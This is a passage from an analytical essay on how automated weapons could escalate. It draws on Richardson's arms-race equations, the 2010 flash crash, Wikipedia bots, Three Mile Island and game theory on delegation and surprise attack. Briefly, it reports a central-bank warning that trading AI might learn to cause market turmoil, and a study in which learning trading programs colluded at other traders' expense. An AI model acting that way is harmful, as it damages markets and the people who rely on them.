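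The fit is striking, but it rests on four plotted points, and the balance point comes from the same data. Smith adds that exponential growth would look the same if each country were arming for internal reasons, such as the influence of its arms industry, or if both were reacting to a third. He reports that most surveys of later attempts to fit such equations to military spending found limited evidence that stable ones exist. The fit looked more promising for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. These studies all concern military spending rather than combat. In a rare attempt to apply the equations to a war, *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process* (Lowe and Alcock, 1969) replaced arms spending with casualties. It reported that the equations described the escalation in Vietnam, though its evidence did not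 support the wider hypothesis that escalating limited wars are less calculated than declared ones.

Smith quotes Richardson as saying that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Richardson did not expect governments to follow them under all conditions. Because governments sometimes do stop to think, the equations are a doubtful model of them, but a better model of software that follows a fixed response rule.

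### Speed and human delay

The two Amazon sellers completed one round a day. Two swarms might complete one every second, while Altmann and Sauer allow a human operator up to a few seconds for communications and a few minutes for thinking. If a round takes $T$ seconds and a person needs $D$ seconds to step in, the size of each action will have grown by a factor of $(ab)^{D/T}$ by then. At one round a second, the size of the latest action relative to the first is as follows.

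| Loop gain | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.002 | almost zero |
| 1.04 | 1.5 | 11 | about 1,200 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 300 | about 28 million |

At one round a second, an exchange with a gain of 1.1 would grow to about 300 times its original size in the minute a person might need to react, while one with a gain of 0.9 would fade to almost nothing. At one round a day, the same growth would take two months. Faster rounds therefore make an instability already in the rules grow more quickly, but they do not create one. If the gain is below 1, running the loop a thousand times faster ends the exchange sooner without changing the total damage.

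This holds only if the multipliers stay fixed while the loop speeds up, and often they would not. An officer who sees a single stray shot may decide not to respond, which keeps his side's average multiplier low. If the loop becomes too fast for him to intervene, his side loses that restraint and its multiplier rises. In that case automation has made the exchange unstable by removing the officer's restraint. A program that ignored the same shots would keep the multiplier low at any speed.

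Timing can also matter by itself. In Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, each side's fear and its restraint both depend on how things stood some time $\tau$ ago. The condition $ab > kl$ is then necessary but no longer sufficient. The delay must also be shorter than

$$\tau_- = \frac{\pi}{4(ab-kl)}\left[(a+b) - \sqrt{(a+b)^2 - 4(ab-kl)}\right].$$

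Suppose the reactions $k$ and $l$ are both 1 per year and the brakes $a$ and $b$ are both 2 per year. Without delay this pair is stable, since $ab = 4$ is well above $kl = 1$. But the formula gives $\tau_- \approx 0.52$ years, so if information and decisions lag by more than about six months, each side keeps cutting after it should have stopped, then builds too much to compensate, and the swings grow.

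In that model, quick reactions help stability because restraint acts as quickly as fear. With automated weapons, machines could return fire at once while people apply restraint only minutes later. Until they do, only $k$ and $l$ affect the exchange, and it grows at the rate $\sqrt{kl}$ however strong the later restraint is.

### What sets the gain between two weapons

In the glint scene, the false trigger produces the first action, $A_0$, and the rules of return fire set the multipliers. A swarm's multiplier is easy to underestimate because several drones may answer the same shot. Suppose each of ten drones has an 80 percent chance of detecting an incoming shot and fires one shot back if it does. Each drone follows a one-for-one rule, but the swarm returns an average of eight shots for every one fired at it. If the drones coordinate so that only one of them replies, the multiplier falls to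 about 1.

Better sensors make a false first shot less likely, but they also detect more of the real shots that follow, which raises the multiplier. Poor sensors can raise it too, if they count explosions or falling debris as new launches. So a military could truthfully report that its drones make fewer mistakes, even though the two sides' drones together have become more dangerous.

Altmann and Sauer report that some advocates of autonomous weapons think a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait before returning fire. The delay would give people more time, but the loop gain would not change if every shot still drew the same reply. The gain would fall only if the machine used the delay to discard false detections or did not respond to a single shot. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, a side that waits may also lose its drones.

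Richardson considered another way of responding that cannot run away. If each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of the other's, the first equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = K(y - x) - ax + g,$$

and the second changes in the same way, with a coefficient $L$. The condition for stability is now $(a+K)(b+L) > KL$, which always holds. Richardson thought this version inadequate for countries because arms races do occur. For software it is a design option, in which a swarm subtracts what it has already fired from what it has received and answers only the difference. But it depends on an accurate count, since a swarm that overestimates incoming fire would see a gap where none exists.

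Response thresholds make a system look safer in small tests than it is. Suppose both swarms ignore any volley of fewer than five shots and answer anything larger with two shots for each one received. Four shots draw no reply, but five draw ten, which draw twenty, then forty. The standoff is stable only against small disturbances, and years of minor incidents that came to nothing would not show how much larger a volley would have to be to start an escalation.

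Chance has a similar effect. If each shot draws a random number of shots in reply, averaging 1.1 and following a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events), more than four in five exchanges that begin with a single shot die out. Those that survive their first rounds can grow very large.

### Where the model breaks down

No exchange grows forever, because ammunition runs out. If each swarm had 1,000 shots and fired two for every one it received, the two could keep up for ten volleys. The first swarm would then need 1,024 shots for its next reply and have 659 left. Doubling both stocks would add only one full volley. Ammunition therefore limits the damage, but both sides may lose everything they have before it runs out. A cap written into the software could stop the exchange much earlier.

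Losses also lower the loop gain as the exchange goes on. If each round destroys a quarter of the drones on both sides, both multipliers fall by a quarter. After one round, a loop gain of 1.5 drops to 0.84, which is low enough to make the loop stable.

A more serious weakness is that real responses are often not proportional. A force might answer three drones by destroying the base that launched them, or by switching from drones to missiles, and a single multiplier does not capture that change in kind. Responses can also shrink. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, called this sort of equation a caricature, and his version there includes a term for submissiveness, because arms are meant to overawe an enemy as well as alarm him. Software could include something similar, such as a rule to withdraw when outnumbered. The multiplier would then fall as incoming fire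 increased, and an escalating exchange could stop.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Suppose each of three swarms fires 0.6 shots in response to every shot either of the others fires, whoever the target is. Any two alone have a loop gain of 0.36, so their exchange dies away quickly. When all three fire equally, each responds to the shots of both others and fires 1.2 times as many as it did before, so the exchange grows. Two allied swarms that both respond to an attack on either of them might create this problem even if nobody changes a rule.

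A loop at machine speed also requires autonomous weapons on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer concede. If one side has none, it can still shoot back and keep the loop going, but each round has to wait for a person to decide.

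## What stock-market crashes, editing bots and industrial accidents show

The loop model has two sides and a few simple rules, whereas real automated systems often involve thousands of programs with different owners. Most evidence about how so many programs behave together comes from civilian systems. Writers on war most often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

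### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the two US agencies that oversee these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on the findings. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buyers were scarce. Much of the trading was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000 at the time. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., New York time.

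At 2:32 a mutual-fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its software to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

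High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell very quickly, and they try to hold little at any moment. They probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3 percent. Their rapid trading also raised the market's volume, and because the fund company's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster.

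By 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Over the next 15 seconds or so they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those seconds, and standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

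At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, but the market now absorbed the sales.

Trading in individual shares was meanwhile breaking down too. The fall in prices triggered automatic pauses that many trading firms had built into their systems. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at bids as low as a penny, which dealers post only because they have to quote some price. Shares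 in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 at 2:50. Most shares were trading normally again by about 3 p.m., and after the close the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 level.

Pausing helped that day when the exchange stopped everyone at once, because buyers had time to return. It made things worse when firms stopped one by one, because those still trading had fewer and fewer others to trade with.

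### Was it a runaway loop?

The reconstruction contains a feedback loop. If each contract the program sold led to $m$ contracts of trading over the next minute, including the sale itself, the program would sell another $0.09m$ contracts in response. The loop gain is therefore $0.09m$, which exceeds 1 when $m$ is above about 11. If a buyer keeps the contract, $m$ is 1 and the selling dies out. If computers pass each contract around a dozen times, each round of selling triggers a slightly larger one. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a program can become dangerous when the traders around it change their behavior, even if its own rule stays the same.

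Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, give more weight to the size of the sale. They had the transaction records of every account that traded the E-Mini on the day of the crash and the three days before, more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that traded often but held few contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings changed as the price moved. The pattern during the fall was statistically much the same as on the three earlier days. Together, the traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. On this explanation, the sale was larger than the people and programs willing to hold contracts for a few minutes could absorb.

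These results count against the popular idea that the high-frequency programs panicked or malfunctioned. They don't rule out a feedback loop, which can occur without any program changing its rule. The Amazon booksellers' programs kept following the same rules as they raised a book's price to $23.7 million. For a military, the unchanged behaviour is probably the study's most worrying finding, because it means a program can perform normally for days and then take part in a crash without doing anything new.

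Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, another paper with the same main title, emphasizes the links between markets. Traders normally keep the E-Mini's price in line with that of a fund tracking the same index by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, which would have left the large seller dependent on buyers in a single market.

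### The trader in his parents' house

Five years after the crash, the authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house. He had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. At 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, Sarao cancelled orders making up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the market.

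Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders that day. He accepted more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. The original charges carried up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

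Sarao's guilt does not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it. They used data on orders as well as completed trades, timed to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They think an unsettled market and the fund company's sale are enough to explain the crash. But they admit they can't rule out that some program reacted to orders like his, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the programs responded to.

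Aldrich and his co-authors also question whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Some trade reports were arriving up to 90 seconds late, and shortly after the pause they began to be labelled as delayed. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. The confusion may have driven buyers away until the labels brought them back, although the researchers called this idea preliminary, and the agencies' staffs did not consider late data the main cause. If this idea were right, the flash crash would be weaker evidence for circuit breakers than people usually assume.

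Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Investigators had detailed trading records, subpoena powers and eventually a confession, and economists still disagreed about what caused the crash. After an exchange between two swarms, governments might have to decide within hours who started it, with worse records and no access to the other side's software. Blaming the wrong side could prolong the fighting after the machines had stopped.

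### Newer trading software

Similar events followed the flash crash, in the market for US government debt in October 2014 and in the pound in October 2016. More recent work is about programs that learn. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and then all sell together. It also said that a model trained to make money might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee did not claim that a model had caused a crash in this way.

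*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes an experiment with a different result, in which several trading programs learned by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs often learned to hold back from competing, which raised their profits at other traders' expense, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. In one version, a program traded cautiously until the price suggested that a rival had stopped doing so, and then traded aggressively.

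Regulators dislike this result because it resembles a cartel, but it would be good news for two armies, because it means opposing programs can learn mutual restraint. The trading programs needed a huge number of rounds to learn it, however, including many in which restraint failed. Two armies could only practise that much in simulation, each against its own guess at how the enemy would behave.

### From the market to the battlefield

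Several parts of the flash crash have military counterparts. The fund company's program did what its owner had asked, but other programs' responses caused the trouble. The decisive part of the fall was over before most people could have understood it. Spoofing resembles the decoys and feints that armies have long used, but it targets software. Aldrich and his co-authors ran a simulation in which the chance of another crash depended on the ratio of fast traders, who take up existing offers, to slower investors. An army that replaces slow human decisions with fast automatic ones might similarly remove what absorbs shocks.

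The market's recovery is harder to apply to warfare. When a share becomes cheap, buyers push its price back towards its old level because the company still has its factories and customers. No similar process restores a drone that an enemy has shot down, and a weakened force may even invite another attack. The exchanges also reversed the worst trades that evening, but no authority can reverse the damage from an explosion.

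War has no equivalent of the Chicago exchange, which could stop every E-Mini trader with one rule. Regulators also had time to learn from the crash. By June 2010 the SEC had approved five-minute pauses for S&P 500 shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes, and firms had to accept them. An army can build a limit into its own weapons, but limiting both sides requires an agreement with its opponent.

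In other respects, war is easier to stop than a market crash. The high-frequency traders could sell the same contract repeatedly, but a drone that attacks by blowing itself up can attack only once. Drones are also much slower than trading orders, which pass between computers in Chicago and New Jersey in a few thousandths of a second. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. If two forces stay that far apart and have nothing faster, people have some time to react after a launch. The analogy is therefore strongest for forces that are very close, like the swarms in the glint scene, and for lasers or cyberattacks, which arrive almost instantly.

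### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia offers a slower, less dramatic example. Volunteers write programs, called bots, that correct spelling, remove vandalism and maintain links. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined edits from 2001 to 2010 in 13 language editions and counted reverts, which undo changes by restoring an earlier version of a page. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

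"Even Good Bots Fight", a study of Wikipedia, concluded that even simple bots with helpful purposes can get into pointless fights that last for years. Bots reverted each other more often than people did, but a typical bot also makes far more edits and so has more chances to revert something, which weakens the comparison. Bots were also slower, typically taking about a month to revert each other, while people often did so within minutes.

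In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed the word "fight". They repeated the analysis with newer data and then looked at what the edits were for. They read samples in context, including the bots' edit summaries and their developers' discussions, and used recurring phrases in the summaries to sort the full set by type. The overwhelming majority of the edits were routine maintenance, and some of that work was closer to teamwork than to conflict.

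Redirects show how this can happen. Suppose a page called "Big Apple" redirects to "New York". When someone renames that article "New York City", one bot updates the redirect. If someone later changes the name back, another bot restores the old redirect. The counting method records that the second bot reverted the first, but both updates were correct, and each responded to a person renaming the article. Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts between bots, but these were rare.

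An analyst could easily make the same mistake with weapons. If a log shows two forces firing in turn, each might be responding to the other's shots, or both might be responding to something else, such as orders from headquarters. A loop gain is meaningful only in the first case. Smith raised the same problem about Richardson's arms-race data.

However, Wikipedia's bots work well together under arrangements that opposing armies don't have. The bots' owners share a goal and discuss their programs in public. Volunteers must approve most bots before they run, an administrator can block one that misbehaves, and anyone can restore a damaged page. The original study and the reply to it are therefore equally weak evidence about whether automated weapons would fight by accident.

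### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a broader explanation for why systems full of sensible parts go wrong after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but still needed cooling. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it.

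That valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had been sent an electrical signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

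None of these faults would have been a disaster alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

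Perrow thought accidents of this kind required both complex interactions and tight coupling. A university has complex interactions, but its coupling is loose, so people usually have time to sort out a surprise. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect one another. Extra safety equipment, such as the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island, doesn't necessarily help, because it adds parts that can interact.

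Two opposing swarms seem to have both properties. Nobody can test them together, so their interactions will include surprises, and each shot may trigger the next within a second. Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons for these reasons. The usual military example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The theory also suggests loosening the coupling by keeping forces further apart or making weapons wait for confirmation.

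Three Mile Island also shows that having time to intervene is not always enough. The operators had more than two hours, but they misunderstood what was happening, and their intervention made it worse. A supervisor watching a swarm might do the same, even if the exchange were slow enough to stop.

But the theory is hard to test because it does not specify how often accidents should happen, so a plant that runs safely for forty years does not refute it. Also, unlike a battle, a reactor has one owner, who can shut all of it down. The reactor's leftover heat fades once the nuclear reaction stops, but an enemy's weapons keep working after one side shuts down its own.

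### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some hazardous organisations have so few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land and take off close to fuel, weapons and one another, and many of the sailors are young and leave the ship after a few years. The researchers credited the good safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and letting whoever is closest to a problem decide what to do. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. On this view, a well-run organisation can manage the kind of system that Perrow thought was bound to fail.

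The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces had as much reason as any organisation to be highly reliable, but he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

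Sagan thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that no accidental nuclear war happened and that somebody stopped the planes. Both points are fair, but the officer could stop the planes only because they took minutes to get moving and their pilots could see his headlights.

Much of what makes a carrier safe would be hard to reproduce between two automated forces. The crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and learns from small mistakes, while opposing swarms might meet only once. An army could still apply the carrier's methods to its own weapons, which would probably reduce false alarms and misfires. But it can't control how its opponent responds, so two forces with excellent safety records could still have a loop gain above 1.

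## Why each side has reason to act faster and to strike first

A government could fully understand runaway loops and still build the weapons that produce them. Keeping a person in the decision process makes an exchange slower and safer for both sides, but it puts that government's force at a disadvantage against a rival that has removed people from its own process. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

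### The choice to take people out of the loop

A remotely controlled drone has to send its picture to an operator and wait for a command. Altmann and Sauer expect a drone without that link to have a clear tactical advantage, because it avoids the delay and gives the enemy no signal to jam or hijack. However, its software could fire on its own side faster than anyone could stop it, which they note gives armies a reason to keep people involved.

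A simple game combines these considerations. Countries A and B must each decide whether to require human approval for attacks or delegate the decision to software. Let $g$ be the gain from being faster than the other side, and $l$ the loss from being slower. Delegation can also start a war by accident. Let $c$ be the expected harm to each country from this risk if only one of them delegates, and $d$ the expected harm if both do. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are symmetric.

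| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | $0$ | $-l-c$ |
| A delegates | $g-c$ | $-d$ |

Delegating is better for A whatever B does if

$$g > c \quad\text{and}\quad l > d-c.$$

If B has already delegated, A adds $d-c$ to the accident risk by delegating too. Suppose $g=4$, $l=5$, $c=1$ and $d=3$. If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by delegating and 0 otherwise. If B delegates, A gets -3 by delegating and -6 otherwise. A does better by delegating in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and get -3 each, although each would have got 0 if both had kept human approval.

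With different payoffs, the countries can avoid the race. If being faster gains a country only 0.5, it does best to copy its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both countries keep human approval and one in which both delegate. Human control can then last as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. That trust is hard to establish when an army can change its software minutes after an inspection.

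If two automated forces are much more dangerous together than one alone, say $d=8$, a country whose rival has delegated gets -6 by staying slow and -8 by delegating too, so it does better to stay slow. The loop argument suggests that $d$ could be far above $c$, since an exchange can run at machine speed only when both sides are automated. But nobody can test opposing systems together before a war, so governments have to guess $d$, and a government that guesses too low will delegate when it shouldn't.

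### What officials have said

Robert Work, then the second-ranking official at the Pentagon, said in March 2016 that "we will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", according to the Pentagon's news service (Pellerin, 2016). He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. According to Altmann and Sauer, he also conceded that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that it would then have to decide how to compete.

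Work repeated the promise in Brussels the next month. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said that in the US conception humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period". He then described an attack by 60 missiles, too many for a person to sort out, in which the machine would do what it was programmed to do. A slide in Scharre's *The Terminator Dilemma* quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

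Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was less willing to wait and see. Breaking Defense reported his warning that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries did not. Both men were worried about $l$, the loss from being slower. They could have this worry without seeking an advantage, and an official in Moscow or Beijing could reason the same way about Washington.

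Work told his Brussels audience that the American lead in technology was eroding, and that losing it would weaken deterrence and make crises less stable. He expected rivals to copy whatever the United States built, wanted the country to stay ahead of them, and did not regard the race as destabilising. A clear lead may well discourage the weaker side from attacking, but only one country can have it, so if two countries both think they need it, they have an arms race.

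By January 2026 official policy put even more emphasis on speed. In that month's AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers intend. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It also sets up Swarm Forge, a project to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. It lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. A few days later, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*,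 Hegseth praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell".

The strategy covers how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and does not mention human approval of attacks, so it is not evidence that the United States has decided to delegate. But Hegseth's comparison has the same form as the condition $l > d-c$, in which the disadvantage of being slow outweighs the added risk of an accident. He did not estimate either one. Less testing would probably raise the accident risk and would certainly make it harder to measure.

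### Schelling's surprise attack

A faster force does not necessarily have a reason to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of each other's fear could by itself drive two rational opponents to war. His example, in a reprint of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), is an armed householder facing an armed burglar when neither wants to shoot.

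Suppose each country can hold or strike, with these payoffs to A.

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3 | -10 |
| A strikes | 2 | -5 |

A likes peace best, since even a successful surprise attack is worth only 2. But if war is coming anyway, A would much rather strike than be caught waiting. Let $p$ be the probability that A puts on B striking. On average, holding gives A

$$3(1-p)-10p = 3-13p,$$

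while striking gives

$$2(1-p)-5p = 2-7p.$$

Holding is better only if $3-13p > 2-7p$, which means $p < 1/6$. Peace is an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking an opponent it expects to hold, but it lasts only while each side puts the chance of being attacked below one in six. If a false rumour raises A's estimate of $p$ from 10 to 20 percent, A should strike, even though it still prefers peace and B may never have intended to attack.

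Now suppose that being struck first means a loss of 20 instead of 10. The condition for holding becomes $3-23p > 2-7p$, or $p < 1/16$. A government that puts the chance of attack at 10 percent would have held before but now strikes, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

Schelling's payoffs were different, but he gave a general rule that produces both limits. A side should hold only while the odds of being attacked are below

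$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{\text{cost of striking when the other would have held}}{\text{cost of holding when the other strikes}}.$$

In the first example, A loses 1 point by striking a peaceful opponent (3 minus 2) and 5 points by failing to strike a hostile one (-5 minus -10). A therefore does better by striking if the probability that the opponent is hostile is above one in six. A new weapon lowers this threshold, and so makes peace more fragile, if it reduces the loss from a needless attack or increases the loss from waiting.

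### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that when both sides know the underlying risks and calculate correctly, their fear of each other either adds nothing to the original risk of attack or makes war certain. It does not build gradually, with A's fear frightening B and B's fear frightening A still more, until one of them attacks. Suppose each side has a known 10 percent chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, which is too low to make either strike in self-defence. Both can see this, so neither has anything more to fear. If B's chance is instead 20 percent, which is high enough to make A strike, B knows that A will strike and so strikes too.

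Small risks can still add up over a long standoff. Suppose B has a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake in any given hour, and A is sure to surprise B if it strikes now. Striking is worth 2 to A. Holding for $n$ hours is worth $3-13P$, where $P = 1-0.99^n$ is the chance that B attacks in that time. The value of holding drops just below 2 at eight hours, so A does better to strike immediately if it expects the standoff to last at least that long.

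When two sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear increases the other's. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger an attack on an innocent opponent. Making the system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If A grows more afraid of B, it has reason to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. B sees this greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive.

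Schelling showed that such a process settles only if the product of the two sides' responses is below 1. This is the loop-gain condition again, with probabilities of attack in place of shots. Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to it half of the chance it sees that the other side will attack. Both end up at 4 percent. If each adds nine-tenths instead, both end up at 20 percent, which is above the limit of one in six.

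In an autonomous weapon, the warning system and the decision to fire may be parts of the same program, and its sensitivity may be a single number that someone can change in a crisis and the other side can't see. Schelling noticed that two opponents with equal underlying risks could both be better off if neither had a warning system, because false alarms could not then start a war, but each still wants one for itself. Giving up warning would also be unsafe if a side would gain more from a surprise attack on a defenceless opponent than from peace.

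### Do swarms favour whoever strikes first?

Altmann and Sauer's argument about incentives depends on swarms making it more valuable to strike first, and it belongs to an older line of thought. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that wars become more likely when technology, geography or politics makes attacking easier and more effective (summarised in Fearon 1997, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*). But a weapon can make attacking easy without making it urgent. If A could strike just as well next week, even after B had attacked it, A has no reason to hurry.

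Swarms create urgency when one side can destroy the other's swarm before it is used. Two swarms in the air at close range are an extreme case, and their limited battery life adds to the urgency because a small drone waiting in the air must soon attack or return. A side caught waiting then loses more, as in the example where the limit fell from 1/6 to 1/16.

A drone swarm may be much easier to destroy before it disperses than after. Altmann and Sauer give the example of two fighter jets releasing a swarm of Perdix drones, small aircraft that the Pentagon had flown 103 at a time. An opponent can eliminate the swarm by destroying the two jets while it is still aboard, but has to hit perhaps a hundred drones once they have spread out. Work made a similar argument about satellites. He wanted them smaller and more numerous because an adversary would struggle to attack 150 of them. Low cost can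 therefore make a first strike less attractive, if the owner uses the savings to buy more drones and disperse them.

Removing crews also has mixed effects. An attacker that risks no pilots may find a successful strike more attractive. If it values one at 2.5 instead of 2, the limit falls from 1/6 to 1/11. But a defender that loses machines instead of people suffers less when it is struck first. If that loss drops from 10 to 8 and nothing else changes, the limit rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Both changes together give 1/7, close to the original 1/6. The greater danger is that a successful strike without crews becomes worth more than peace, which is valued at 3, because a government would then attack even an opponent it knew to be peaceful.

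Autonomous defence can make waiting much safer. Suppose a surprise attack succeeds only half the time, and otherwise the defender reacts fast enough that the result is the same as if both had struck. Attacking a side that holds is then worth an average of -1.5 instead of 2, and holding while the other side attacks is worth -7.5 instead of -10. The limit rises from 1/6 to 9/14, or about 64 percent, so a country with such a defence could think an attack more likely than not and still do better to wait.

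How much a defence helps depends on whether it can cope with the attack. A system that stops 60 missiles may fail against 600 cheap drones. A fast defence that also fires back at suspected launchers could increase the chance of the mistaken attack that the other side fears. A country that can shoot down most of the retaliation also has less to lose by attacking.

Whether swarms reward a first strike depends on the circumstances. They seem most likely to do so when they are close together, concentrated on a few carriers or bases, and poorly defended. The war in Ukraine provides little evidence on this because it was already under way when drones arrived in large numbers.

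### Pre-emptive wars are rare

The historical record is the main problem for this line of argument. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Leaders have often feared attack but have usually waited. In October 1973 Israel's government expected an attack within hours but decided not to strike first, partly because it feared losing American support. A payoff table that covers only military results would leave out that risk.

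*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) reports a larger count, which does not contradict the smaller one because it combines two kinds of war. A pre-emptive war answers an attack that seems imminent, whereas a preventive war begins because a government thinks fighting later would be worse. Lindley classed about 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 as one or the other. His data did not include timing, so he could not separate the two. He also classed wars mainly by whether a country content with the existing order had attacked one that wanted to change it, which is only a rough guide to motive.

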